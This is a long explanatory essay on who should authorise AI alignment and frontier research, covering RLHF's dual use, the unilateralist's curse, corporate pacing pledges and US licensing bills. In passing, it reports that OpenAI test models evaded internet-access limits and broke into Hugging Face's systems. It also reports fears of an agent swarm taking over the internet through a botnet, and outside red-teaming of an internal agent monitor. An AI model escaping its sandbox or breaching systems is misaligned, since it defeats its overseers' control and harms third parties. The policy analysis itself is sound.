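# Who should decide which AI alignment research may proceed

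## What is being decided, and where permission can be required

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and to find out when they do not. It includes new ways of training a model, tests for deception, tools for examining a model's internal workings, and safeguards for systems that nobody fully trusts. Some of this work can also speed up AI development, help someone misuse AI, or cause harm during the research itself. Researchers, companies and governments therefore disagree about who, if anyone, should have the power to permit it, restrict it or keep it secret. The dispute also covers the development of the most advanced AI models, because much alignment research is impossible without them.

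Suppose a team finds a method that makes a language model much better at following instructions. Customers will pay more for the improved model, which makes the next one more profitable to build. The model will also follow a fraudster's instructions better. Who may stop the team, and at what point?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was in roughly this position in 2022. Its model GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text, not to do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team addressed this. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its predictions as scores to adjust GPT-3 further. Researchers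 call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The contractors preferred a version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Ouyang and colleagues presented this as alignment research and also wrote that such work makes models "easier to misuse". InstructGPT usually followed the user's instructions even when that could lead to harm. When the researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

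### Alignment, capability and dual use

Capability research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Like alignment research, it is defined by its aim, so one piece of work can easily advance both. The OpenAI team judged that RLHF did more to make models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size would have. An online essay, *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, goes further and treats alignment as a type of capability, on the grounds that a brilliant system is useless to its owner if it does not do what the owner wants.

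Dual-use means able to serve both a beneficial and a harmful purpose, but the essay points out that people use the term in several senses. Nuclear technology is dual-use because the same equipment can serve a power station or a bomb, and an inspector can establish this by looking at the equipment. Many alignment researchers apply the term to anything that advances both alignment and capabilities. The essay prefers to use it for a technology that is an important prerequisite for both good and bad later technologies. Under that definition, a gatekeeper (a person or body whose permission is needed before work may go ahead) cannot judge a method just by examining it. The gatekeeper has to forecast what other people will build on it, which is much harder.

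A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the most advanced ones in existence. Writers on regulation often include danger in the definition. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The paper suggests that regulators might start by looking for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, and concedes that its definition is too imprecise to put into law. A model that was dangerous when it led the field is no safer once others have overtaken it, so it can still meet the second definition after it stops meeting the first.

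Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it, including by training away its safeguards. Most customers don't get the weights and instead send requests through an API, a connection to a model that stays on the developer's computers. The developer can monitor what these customers do and cut off their access.

### Five points at which someone can refuse

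A gatekeeper can require permission when a team chooses its question, runs an experiment or trains a model, publishes the result, releases the model or its weights, or gives particular outsiders access. Controlling only one of these points leaves gaps at the others, as the case of the instruction-following team shows.

Turning down a research question before work begins takes the least effort, but it is also when a funder or employer knows least about where the research will lead. Researchers first developed RLHF for simple simulated robots and Atari games. To stop InstructGPT at that stage, a reviewer would have had to foresee that a method for training programs to play video games would lead to a commercial chatbot. One funder's refusal also does not stop others from pursuing the same idea.

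The training run is easier to see, at least when it is large. Several proposals for regulation rely on this, but the InstructGPT figures show a problem with it. OpenAI used 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation to train GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second. The reinforcement learning that produced the largest InstructGPT model took 60, or less than 2 per cent of that. The threshold that Anderljung and colleagues floated is about 300 times the computation behind GPT-3 and about 19,000 times the computation in the alignment step. They had later and larger models in mind, so the absolute gap is no criticism of them. The small proportion of computation used for alignment matters more, because a rule that counts only new computation covers the making of a large model but misses a later change that takes little computation and transforms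 the model's usefulness. A legislator could close the gap by also counting the computation behind the original model, but then a small safety experiment on a large model would need a permit too.

Companies can also restrict their own training. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Such a delay can be either a company's choice or a legal duty.

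If a gatekeeper blocks publication of the instruction-following method, competitors and criminals have to rediscover it, but the company that found it keeps using it. If the gatekeeper allows publication but blocks release, anyone with a suitable base model and some money for contractors can repeat the work from the paper. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) distinguishes users who misuse someone else's model from designers who build a model for harmful ends. It cites the inventors of constitutional AI, a training method that relies on a written list of principles, who acknowledged that their work makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Safeguards on a company's own product don't stop others from training such systems.

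Ouyang and colleagues describe three options for access to a language model, each with a drawback. Open release makes harmful uses hard to limit. Restricting access to the few organisations that can afford to train such a model excludes nearly everybody else. Offering the model through an API allows monitoring and the removal of abusers, but it leaves the provider to decide which uses are acceptable.

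Rules about release don't cover a model that its developer is still using in private. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses behind closed doors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 incident that supports this argument, in which OpenAI models under internal testing got round the limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that a test of the finished model just before release could not have caught this. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic has since restricted private use by requiring a 14-day wait before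 the company may use a new model to improve future ones.

Tiered access gives a model only to approved users, while others get a restricted version or nothing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes broad, even anonymous, use of deliberately limited models, registration and identity checks for stronger ones, and frontier models only for vetted organisations and purposes. Under this scheme, the fraudster would have to get past the vetting to use the team's model, but he could still use a copy that somebody else had built from the published method.

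### What a rule restricts, by what standard, and who applies it

Arguments about permission often mix up three separate questions: what the rule covers, what standard it sets, and who applies that standard. The rule might cover a training run, a paper, or a set of weights. The standard might be that the model is no more dangerous than those already on sale, or that its developer has made a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Two people can agree that nobody should release the instruction-following model until it passes a test for misuse, and still disagree about whether OpenAI or a government should decide whether it has passed.

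The reactions to Amodei's calls for a slowdown divide along these lines. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but disputed who should decide and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objected to the policy itself. Amodei wants development to continue at a slower pace, while Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If a government adopted Amodei's policy unchanged, it would address Karpf's objection more than Lifland's.

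Amodei's own proposal for legislation, as ABC News describes it, would block the training or deployment of models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would do the testing. But the testers would not necessarily have the power to block a model, and somebody must still decide what level of capability triggers the rule and how much improvement is enough.

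A standard that sounds technical can also depend on the judgement of people it doesn't name. In the InstructGPT work, "aligned" meant that a few dozen contractors, following instructions written by OpenAI's researchers, preferred the model's answers. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. A law requiring models to be aligned would have to specify whose judgement counts, or leave the choice to whoever runs the test.

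### Why rules for developers also govern safety research

Much alignment research needs more access to a model than a chat window provides. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* includes work on what a model is "thinking" when it produces an answer, and on monitors that read its activations, the numbers passing through the network as it runs. An outsider with ordinary API access sees only text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines white-box access as access to the full activations, weights and architecture, and reports that outside access, often limited to an API, "remains dependent on developer discretion". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators need information about the model and enough time, as well as access to the model itself.

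Researchers can study models whose weights are public, and many do. But the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* page explains that many researchers outside industry cannot do advanced safety work because large models are so expensive to run. The center offers them free use of a cluster of 80 specialised processors. Even with enough hardware, though, an outsider cannot learn from a public model how a company's unreleased model behaves on that company's own systems.

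That requires someone to give the researcher access. In March 2026 one employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. Permission to publish is also separate from permission to look. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers supplied their most capable internal models and a wide range of confidential information, then approved which of that information METR could disclose.

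OpenAI controls outside researchers' access, and the terms of that access can be disputed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot programme much more restrictive. Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden disloyalty to their developers, was to send six people for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it announced that it had secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Within three weeks, its head of research complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation.

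Governments can also be refused access to AI models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the two companies would not let Britain's AI Security Institute test their new models. University researchers may also need approval from their own institution. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined ten programmes that offer AI access to academics. Nine stated who was eligible, and five excluded some types of institution. Lavinda then followed her own award at an American university whose policy required a review even of free AI tools. Eighteen days after her request, she had received an automated ticket but no decision. This is a single case, but it shows that researchers can be awarded access and still be unable to start their research.

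A law addressed to developers also affects who can do safety research, even if its drafters weren't thinking about researchers. A law that punishes companies for leaks gives them a reason to admit fewer outsiders. By contrast, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to bring in "adequately qualified" independent evaluators, and an Illinois statute requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Someone then has to decide who is qualified. Even supporters of outside research want access restricted for a few kinds of work. Anthropic, for example, recommends that tests of whether a model can help build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons take place in secured laboratories, in coordination with governments.

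### Four answers to "who decides"

Researchers and their laboratories could decide for themselves what to study, publish and release. A government could license the work, forbidding certain training runs or releases until a public authority has approved them. A central project could take over the most dangerous research, or an international authority could control it across borders. Or companies, funders, universities, courts and regulators could each hold power over part of the work, with no single gatekeeper.

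## The case for leaving the decision to researchers and laboratories

The OpenAI researchers who made InstructGPT knew before anyone else that their method worked, which prompts drew toxic answers from the model, and how little computation a repeat would take. An official ruling on the method would have had to learn all of this from them. People who want researchers and their employers to decide for themselves argue that those who do the work understand it best and can act on what they know within days. By contrast, the university in Lavinda's account still had not ruled on her request to use AI tools after 18 days.

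A laboratory can also tailor restrictions to each finding. It can publish a safety result but leave out the step that would help an attacker, share the full details with the few people who need them, and publish those details once a defence exists. If a restriction turns out to be too cautious, the laboratory can loosen it without waiting for a legislature.

Scientists made similar arguments long before AI. Some defenders of scientific autonomy value knowledge for its own sake, and hold that it grows fastest when scientists decide for themselves what to study, how to study it and what to publish. Others value its uses, above all in medicine, and expect the benefits of openness to outweigh the occasional misuse. The bioethicist David Resnik adds that a power to censor can discourage research even if nobody exercises it. *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*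 (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022) reviews these arguments and finds that none rules out regulation. It points out that publishing an easy way to synthesise something as deadly and contagious as smallpox could be catastrophic, however much good open science does on average.

The case for self-government depends on researchers holding back dangerous results themselves, as well as on a general preference for openness. The US National Research Council took this position on biology in 2004, when it accepted an initial case for government censorship but recommended relying on scientists' voluntary restraint.

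### How researchers hold things back

Nuclear physicists kept some fission results out of journals before governments took control of the subject, and AI researchers have also tried several kinds of restraint. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that worked on the theory of alignment, adopted one of the strictest policies. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its new results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. He worried that some results might help others build more capable AI. He also wanted MIRI's researchers to be able to follow an idea without first asking whether it would be safe to share.

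In December 2020 MIRI reported that the research programme behind its secrecy policy had largely failed and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. The failure is little evidence of whether the secrecy was wise. Outsiders cannot see any dangerous ideas that MIRI kept from spreading, or most of the failed attempts, which might have saved other alignment researchers some time if published.

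OpenAI took a less absolute approach in February 2019 with GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. It described the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version with 124 million because it feared people would use the larger one for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. This approach, called staged release, gives the developer a chance to look for misuse before each new step. OpenAI also shared larger versions privately with outside researchers. A group at Cornell University found that people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

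By then, others had built their own versions of the full-size model. In August, two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had released one with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that other people could do the same, and that a public model would help researchers detect machine-written text. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also built a copy and announced that he would publish it, but he held it back after talking to OpenAI and others. OpenAI's restraint therefore delayed the public release of a full-size model by about six months. Nobody can say what harm the delay prevented, since little harm followed the full release either.

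In July 2026, Anthropic had an easier decision about whether to publish an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was designed to prevent forgery even by quantum computers. A researcher had found the attack while working with Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had restricted to selected organisations. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review, but the attack effectively halved the strength of its keys. Anthropic published the attack on 28 July in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

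Supporters of self-government have this sort of speed in mind. But nobody had deployed HAWK, so publication exposed no users, while silence might have let a weak scheme become a standard. If the attack had worked on signatures that banks already relied on, the banks would have needed time to replace them before criminals learned of the flaw. One laboratory could not easily have known how many other systems used the same method or how long each would take to repair. Anthropic's handling of HAWK is good evidence that a company can disclose quickly when disclosure is clearly right, but much weaker evidence of how well it would balance disclosure against danger.

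The large developers have written safety frameworks for their own models, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In these frameworks, a company names dangerous abilities in advance, tests its models for them, and sets out the safeguards it will need if they appear. Sam Altman conceded in September 2026 that such frameworks had concentrated on the release of finished models and had not covered development, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman*. OpenAI now writes a safety case before any training run that it expects to "significantly increase capability". Critics dispute the reliability of this form of argument.

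### The unilateralist's curse

The two copies of GPT-2 illustrate a problem that can occur even when nobody is greedy or careless. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when several groups all want what is best for everybody and any of them can act alone, for example by publishing a result. Each group estimates whether publication would do more good than harm, and each estimate contains some error. The most optimistic group therefore decides for all of them, and its estimate may simply be the one with the largest error.

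Suppose the result is in fact harmful, and each of n groups independently has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. One group correctly holds it back with probability 1 − p. All of them do so with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

If each group has a 5 per cent error rate and the groups err independently, the chance that at least one errs is 5 per cent with one group, about 40 per cent with ten and about 64 per cent with twenty. To keep that chance at 5 per cent, ten groups would each have to cut their error rate to about 0.5 per cent. A field can therefore become more dangerous as more laboratories join it, even if each is as careful as before.

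Giving every reviewer a veto would block some safe results. If each of ten reviewers has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a safe result dangerous, the same formula again gives about a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them blocks it. Bostrom and his co-authors also recognised that one party can block a project that the others rightly support. The table adds a rule under which at least six of the ten must favour publication.

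| Rule for ten independent reviewers, each wrong 5% of the time | Chance of publishing a harmful result | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may publish | about 40% | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| Six must agree to publish | about 3 in a million | about 6 in 100,000 |
| Any one may block | about 1 in 10 trillion | about 40% |

The tiny error rates are unrealistic because they assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. Laboratories read the same papers, run similar tests and hire from the same universities. If ten reviewers always made the same mistakes, the error rate would be 5 per cent under every rule. Real groups probably fall between these extremes, so both the curse and the protection from a vote are likely to be weaker than the formula suggests.

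Researchers can coordinate without a government deciding for them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that groups discuss the matter before acting, or that each consider that the others have held back. Leahy did roughly that with his copy of GPT-2. But such a norm binds only those who accept it, and Gokaslan and Cohen had their own reasons for going ahead. A voluntary system can therefore work well in a small field whose members know one another, but fail as the field grows.

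### Pacing the frontier by choice

Developers face a version of the same problem with the speed of frontier AI, and in 2026 their leaders began to say so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was increasingly doing the work of building the next generation of AI, and progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. The second was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

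He had thought little of the calls for a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Now, he argued, there was plenty to study, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
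- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The only commitment Anthropic made on its own was to the evaluators. Agreements between competitors to slow down may break antitrust law, so Amodei asked the US government for help. Constantin reports that Altman backed the call for pacing but replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start.

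The second essay, published on 30 November, explains why Amodei thinks one company's choices can affect the others, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and job candidates choose the company because of it. Amodei asks them to tell the employers they turned down why, and he writes that those employers then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead makes the whole field go faster. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) responds that Anthropic's standards are still far too low, so persuading competitors to copy them does little to make up for also persuading them to race.

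Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the training delay of at least six weeks in the same essay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Anthropic had also paused model launches. On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. A shared limit is harder to arrange than a company's own delay. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted a "reality check" for OpenAI about how hard pacing is, let alone getting every frontier developer to agree on a method.

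*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) argues that a company pausing alone avoids much of the difficulty of defining capability research. An agreement among companies, or a rule from outside, needs a definition that fits all of them, and the InstructGPT work shows how hard that is to write. A single company can define the pause by its own teams and projects. It could stop all its frontier training runs, or smaller capability experiments as well. The staff would move to alignment or to products, and training would resume if nobody else paused. The company could later adapt its definition to what others were doing.

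Irving was answering the writer Scott Alexander, who had criticised the idea that worried employees should stop work at once and warn the world. Alexander wanted to leave room for careful companies to build dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safe. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), on the blog of Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, objects that this amounts to the same plan as open domination by one group, and that everyone who follows it has to believe they are the good guys.

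Anthropic warned in June that a slowdown by one company could backfire if less cautious developers kept going, according to the Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). Irving's condition for resuming partly addresses this, since a company that nobody followed would lose only the time it had spent paused. But the company would still have to judge whether competitors had really stopped. Irving doubts that companies are good at acting on such ambiguous evidence, and he uses this point to argue against Alexander's claim that agreements to pause together are easier to get.

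Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary six-week delay "very substantial" because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Both can be right, because Amodei is describing what Anthropic gives up against its competitors and Lifland is describing what the world gains. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout, and that the 60- to 90-day wait Amodei wants the law to impose would delay it by about two months. All these figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that either wait would be more useful than the six-week delay that made the headlines.

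### Conflicts of interest and missing knowledge

A company that decides whether its own product is too dangerous has money at stake. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, eleven days before it announced the delay, and its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. ABC News reports these figures, along with METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. We can't tell from one day's share price why investors bought, but the two reports show that a company can speed up its research and call for a slowdown without an immediate fall in its share price.

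Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a lab is holding back or following its normal schedule. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of initial training and moved on to the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose a false claim this public. Embedded evaluators could settle such a question if they can see the training plans and are allowed to speak about them.

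Amodei would not give companies the final word. He proposes a law that would let the government block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland expects the government's decisions to involve contested judgement calls, but still thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities for the public. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocks Altman's warnings by wishing there were "someone who could do something about it".

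Even a researcher with no money at stake may not know enough to judge a threat. Evans and colleagues argue that scientists understand their own experiments but usually know little about who might misuse them, and that some of the relevant intelligence is classified. Scientists also need to publish for their careers, and publishers profit from their papers. In 2005 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) approved a paper on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed 50 to 100 million people. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, said he would have published it "even if the NSABB had voted otherwise".

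AI companies have one advantage over a biologist or a journal editor, because they see their own customers attempt fraud and hacking that no government has reported to them. But they can't learn from this what strangers would do with a published method.

Researchers can also disagree with the laboratories that employ them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Amodei's first pacing essay appeared days after an employee quit over safety, although in the essay Amodei gives faster progress and the Hugging Face attack as his reasons. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally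 estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent but judged current models low-risk.

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to the outlet Digital Market Reports. The two resignations weaken the argument from expertise, though they can't establish that either company made the wrong decisions, and many well-informed colleagues stayed. Coxon and Robinson had the close knowledge that is supposed to justify leaving the decision inside the laboratory, but when they disagreed with their employers, the employers decided, and the two could only resign and explain why.

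## The case for a government licence

Coxon and Robinson could resign, but they could not stop a training run. People who favour licensing want somebody outside the company to have that power. The law usually leaves people free to act and holds them responsible afterwards, whereas a licence would require them to get permission first.

### Why ask for permission in advance

The argument starts from harms that nobody can undo. A bank can refund a defrauded customer, but no one can recall an engineered virus once it is spreading, or model weights once thousands of people have copied them. This supports a licence only for systems that could do damage on a very large scale. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a House bill on frontier developers, sets the threshold for a "catastrophic risk" in its July 2026 text at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion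 in property damage, in one incident. This threshold is based on the size of a harm, which isn't quite the same as whether it can be undone.

Developers also don't bear all the losses from a disaster. Suppose a company worth $500 billion expects $10 billion in profit from a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company can't pay out more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $5 billion and release looks profitable. In 1984 the legal economist Steven Shavell gave this limit on what a firm can pay as a reason for safety regulation, along with the chance that a firm escapes a lawsuit altogether. His arguments against regulation were that firms often know more than regulators about their own risks and that regulation costs money even where no accident would have happened. A developer also doesn't collect the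 full value of a cure that somebody finds with its model, so a regulator who counts only harms could block a release that would have done more good than damage.

Punishment may also come too late. A penalty deters people who know they are taking a risk. It does much less to stop a developer who believes that a dangerous model is safe, and such developers are the source of the problem in the unilateralist's curse. Liability still gives firms a reason to look harder for their own mistakes, and some legislators want to combine it with government control. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the government block a model and also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

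The last premise is that only a public authority can compel everyone. In September 2026, before Anthropic's training delay, the office of Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, pointed to promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their technology outran their safeguards, and complained that none of them had taken meaningful steps to honour these. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress left social media companies to regulate themselves and failed. But a US authority can compel only the developers within its reach, which leaves out Chinese companies.

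Much of this argument would also support a flat ban or compulsory insurance, so it does not by itself show that a licence is the answer.

 A licence makes sense only if officials can also tell, from evidence and case by case, which systems are safe enough to allow.

### From application to withdrawal

In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues published the first full statement of the idea. They started from three features of frontier models: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes only after release; developers struggle to stop people from misusing a model already in use; and models spread through open release, theft or imitation. They therefore proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements to let regulators see what companies are building, and some means of enforcing the standards, with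 licensing the strongest option they considered.

Under a full licence, a developer would apply before training, describing the planned run, the abilities it expects the model to have and how it will protect the weights. After training, the developer would submit the results of tests for dangerous abilities and of outsiders' attempts to defeat the safeguards, and perhaps a safety case. The authority could then refuse, approve, or approve with conditions, such as allowing access only through an API. Monitoring would continue after release, because users find new abilities by connecting a model to other tools or training it further. If the evidence changed, the authority could suspend the licence.

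Suspension works well for a model on the developer's own computers, but it does almost nothing about weights the public has downloaded. An authority could not effectively reverse its approval of an open release, so it would have reason to demand stronger evidence before granting it.

Under a licence, a company must wait until the government agrees before it can proceed with a model, whereas under a power to block, it may proceed unless the government objects in time. People often call both licensing. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a September draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models. An understaffed agency would let dangerous models through if it had only a power to block, and would hold up safe ones if it had to license them.

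### A model, a training run or a developer

A government could license a model for release, when there is a finished system to test, but this would be too late to address risks during training or private use. It could license training runs earlier, but it would have to rely on forecasts, and a threshold based on computation would miss later changes that need little computation, such as the fine-tuning that produced InstructGPT.

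In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that regulation should apply to the large companies at the frontier rather than to individual models. They suggested spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. Many of the risks arise from how a company works, including how it protects its weights, what it lets unreleased models do internally, and whether employees can report problems. A rule about one model can miss all of these. Training computation is also becoming a worse guide to a model's ability as developers get more out of models after initial training. Banking regulators already supervise whole institutions. Their argument concerns who should face regulation, and one can accept it without wanting a licence.

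Congress has borrowed part of the idea. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act that covered any developer that trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but required yearly audits and a published safety framework only from those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The office of Rep. Obernolte, a Republican who co-led that version, said the spending test would spare smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape".

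Which alignment researchers need a permit depends on whether the government licenses developers or models. A university group could experiment freely on a large public model under a developer licence, but might have to apply each time it altered one if models were licensed. A developer licence based on spending would also exempt a small company that found an inexpensive way to build dangerous abilities. To address this, legislators could license the largest developers and also require approval for a short list of dangerous activities, whoever carries them out.

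### Who would decide

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework in September 2023 that called for a new independent oversight body. Developers of advanced general-purpose models would have to register with it, test models before deployment and report incidents. The body could also audit companies that sought a licence. The framework never became law.

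Two years later the same senators chose the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would give the department 90 days to set up a testing programme and would fine developers at least $1 million a day for not complying, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Companies would also have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to LegisTrack, another bill-tracking site. The bill is closer to compulsory testing than to licensing, because developers would have to take part but wouldn't need a passing grade for each release. The programme would gather evidence and give Congress options for stricter control.

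ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, went much further in *A Narrow Path* (2024). The report proposed banning the most dangerous abilities, including AI that improves other AI, and requiring licences from a national regulator for large training runs and computing facilities, and for new uses of approved models. It aimed to hold off superintelligence for 20 years, so the regulator would use licences to cap AI's abilities as well as to check for safety.

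By December 2026, Congress was considering several stronger bills. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues see as formalising what the Trump administration already does under Executive Order 14409. They prefer the SAFE AI Act because government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect, which they consider a very long wait.

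| Proposal | Who would decide or test | What the developer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | New independent oversight body | A licence for advanced general-purpose models and some high-risk uses |
| *A Narrow Path* (2024) | National AI regulator | Licences for training, computing facilities and new uses |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Department of Energy | Participation in testing |
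| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | A plan before development and approval before deployment |
| MONITOR Act (2026) | Commerce Department regulator, using independent testers | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (2026 draft) | Commerce Department, with its own evaluators | Compliance with federal standards, subject to a power to block |

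### Would S. 5493 ban automated alignment research?

In September 2026, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate). The Act would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI until a new department had written safety rules, and then let development resume under those rules. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would submit plans before development and need final approval before public deployment.

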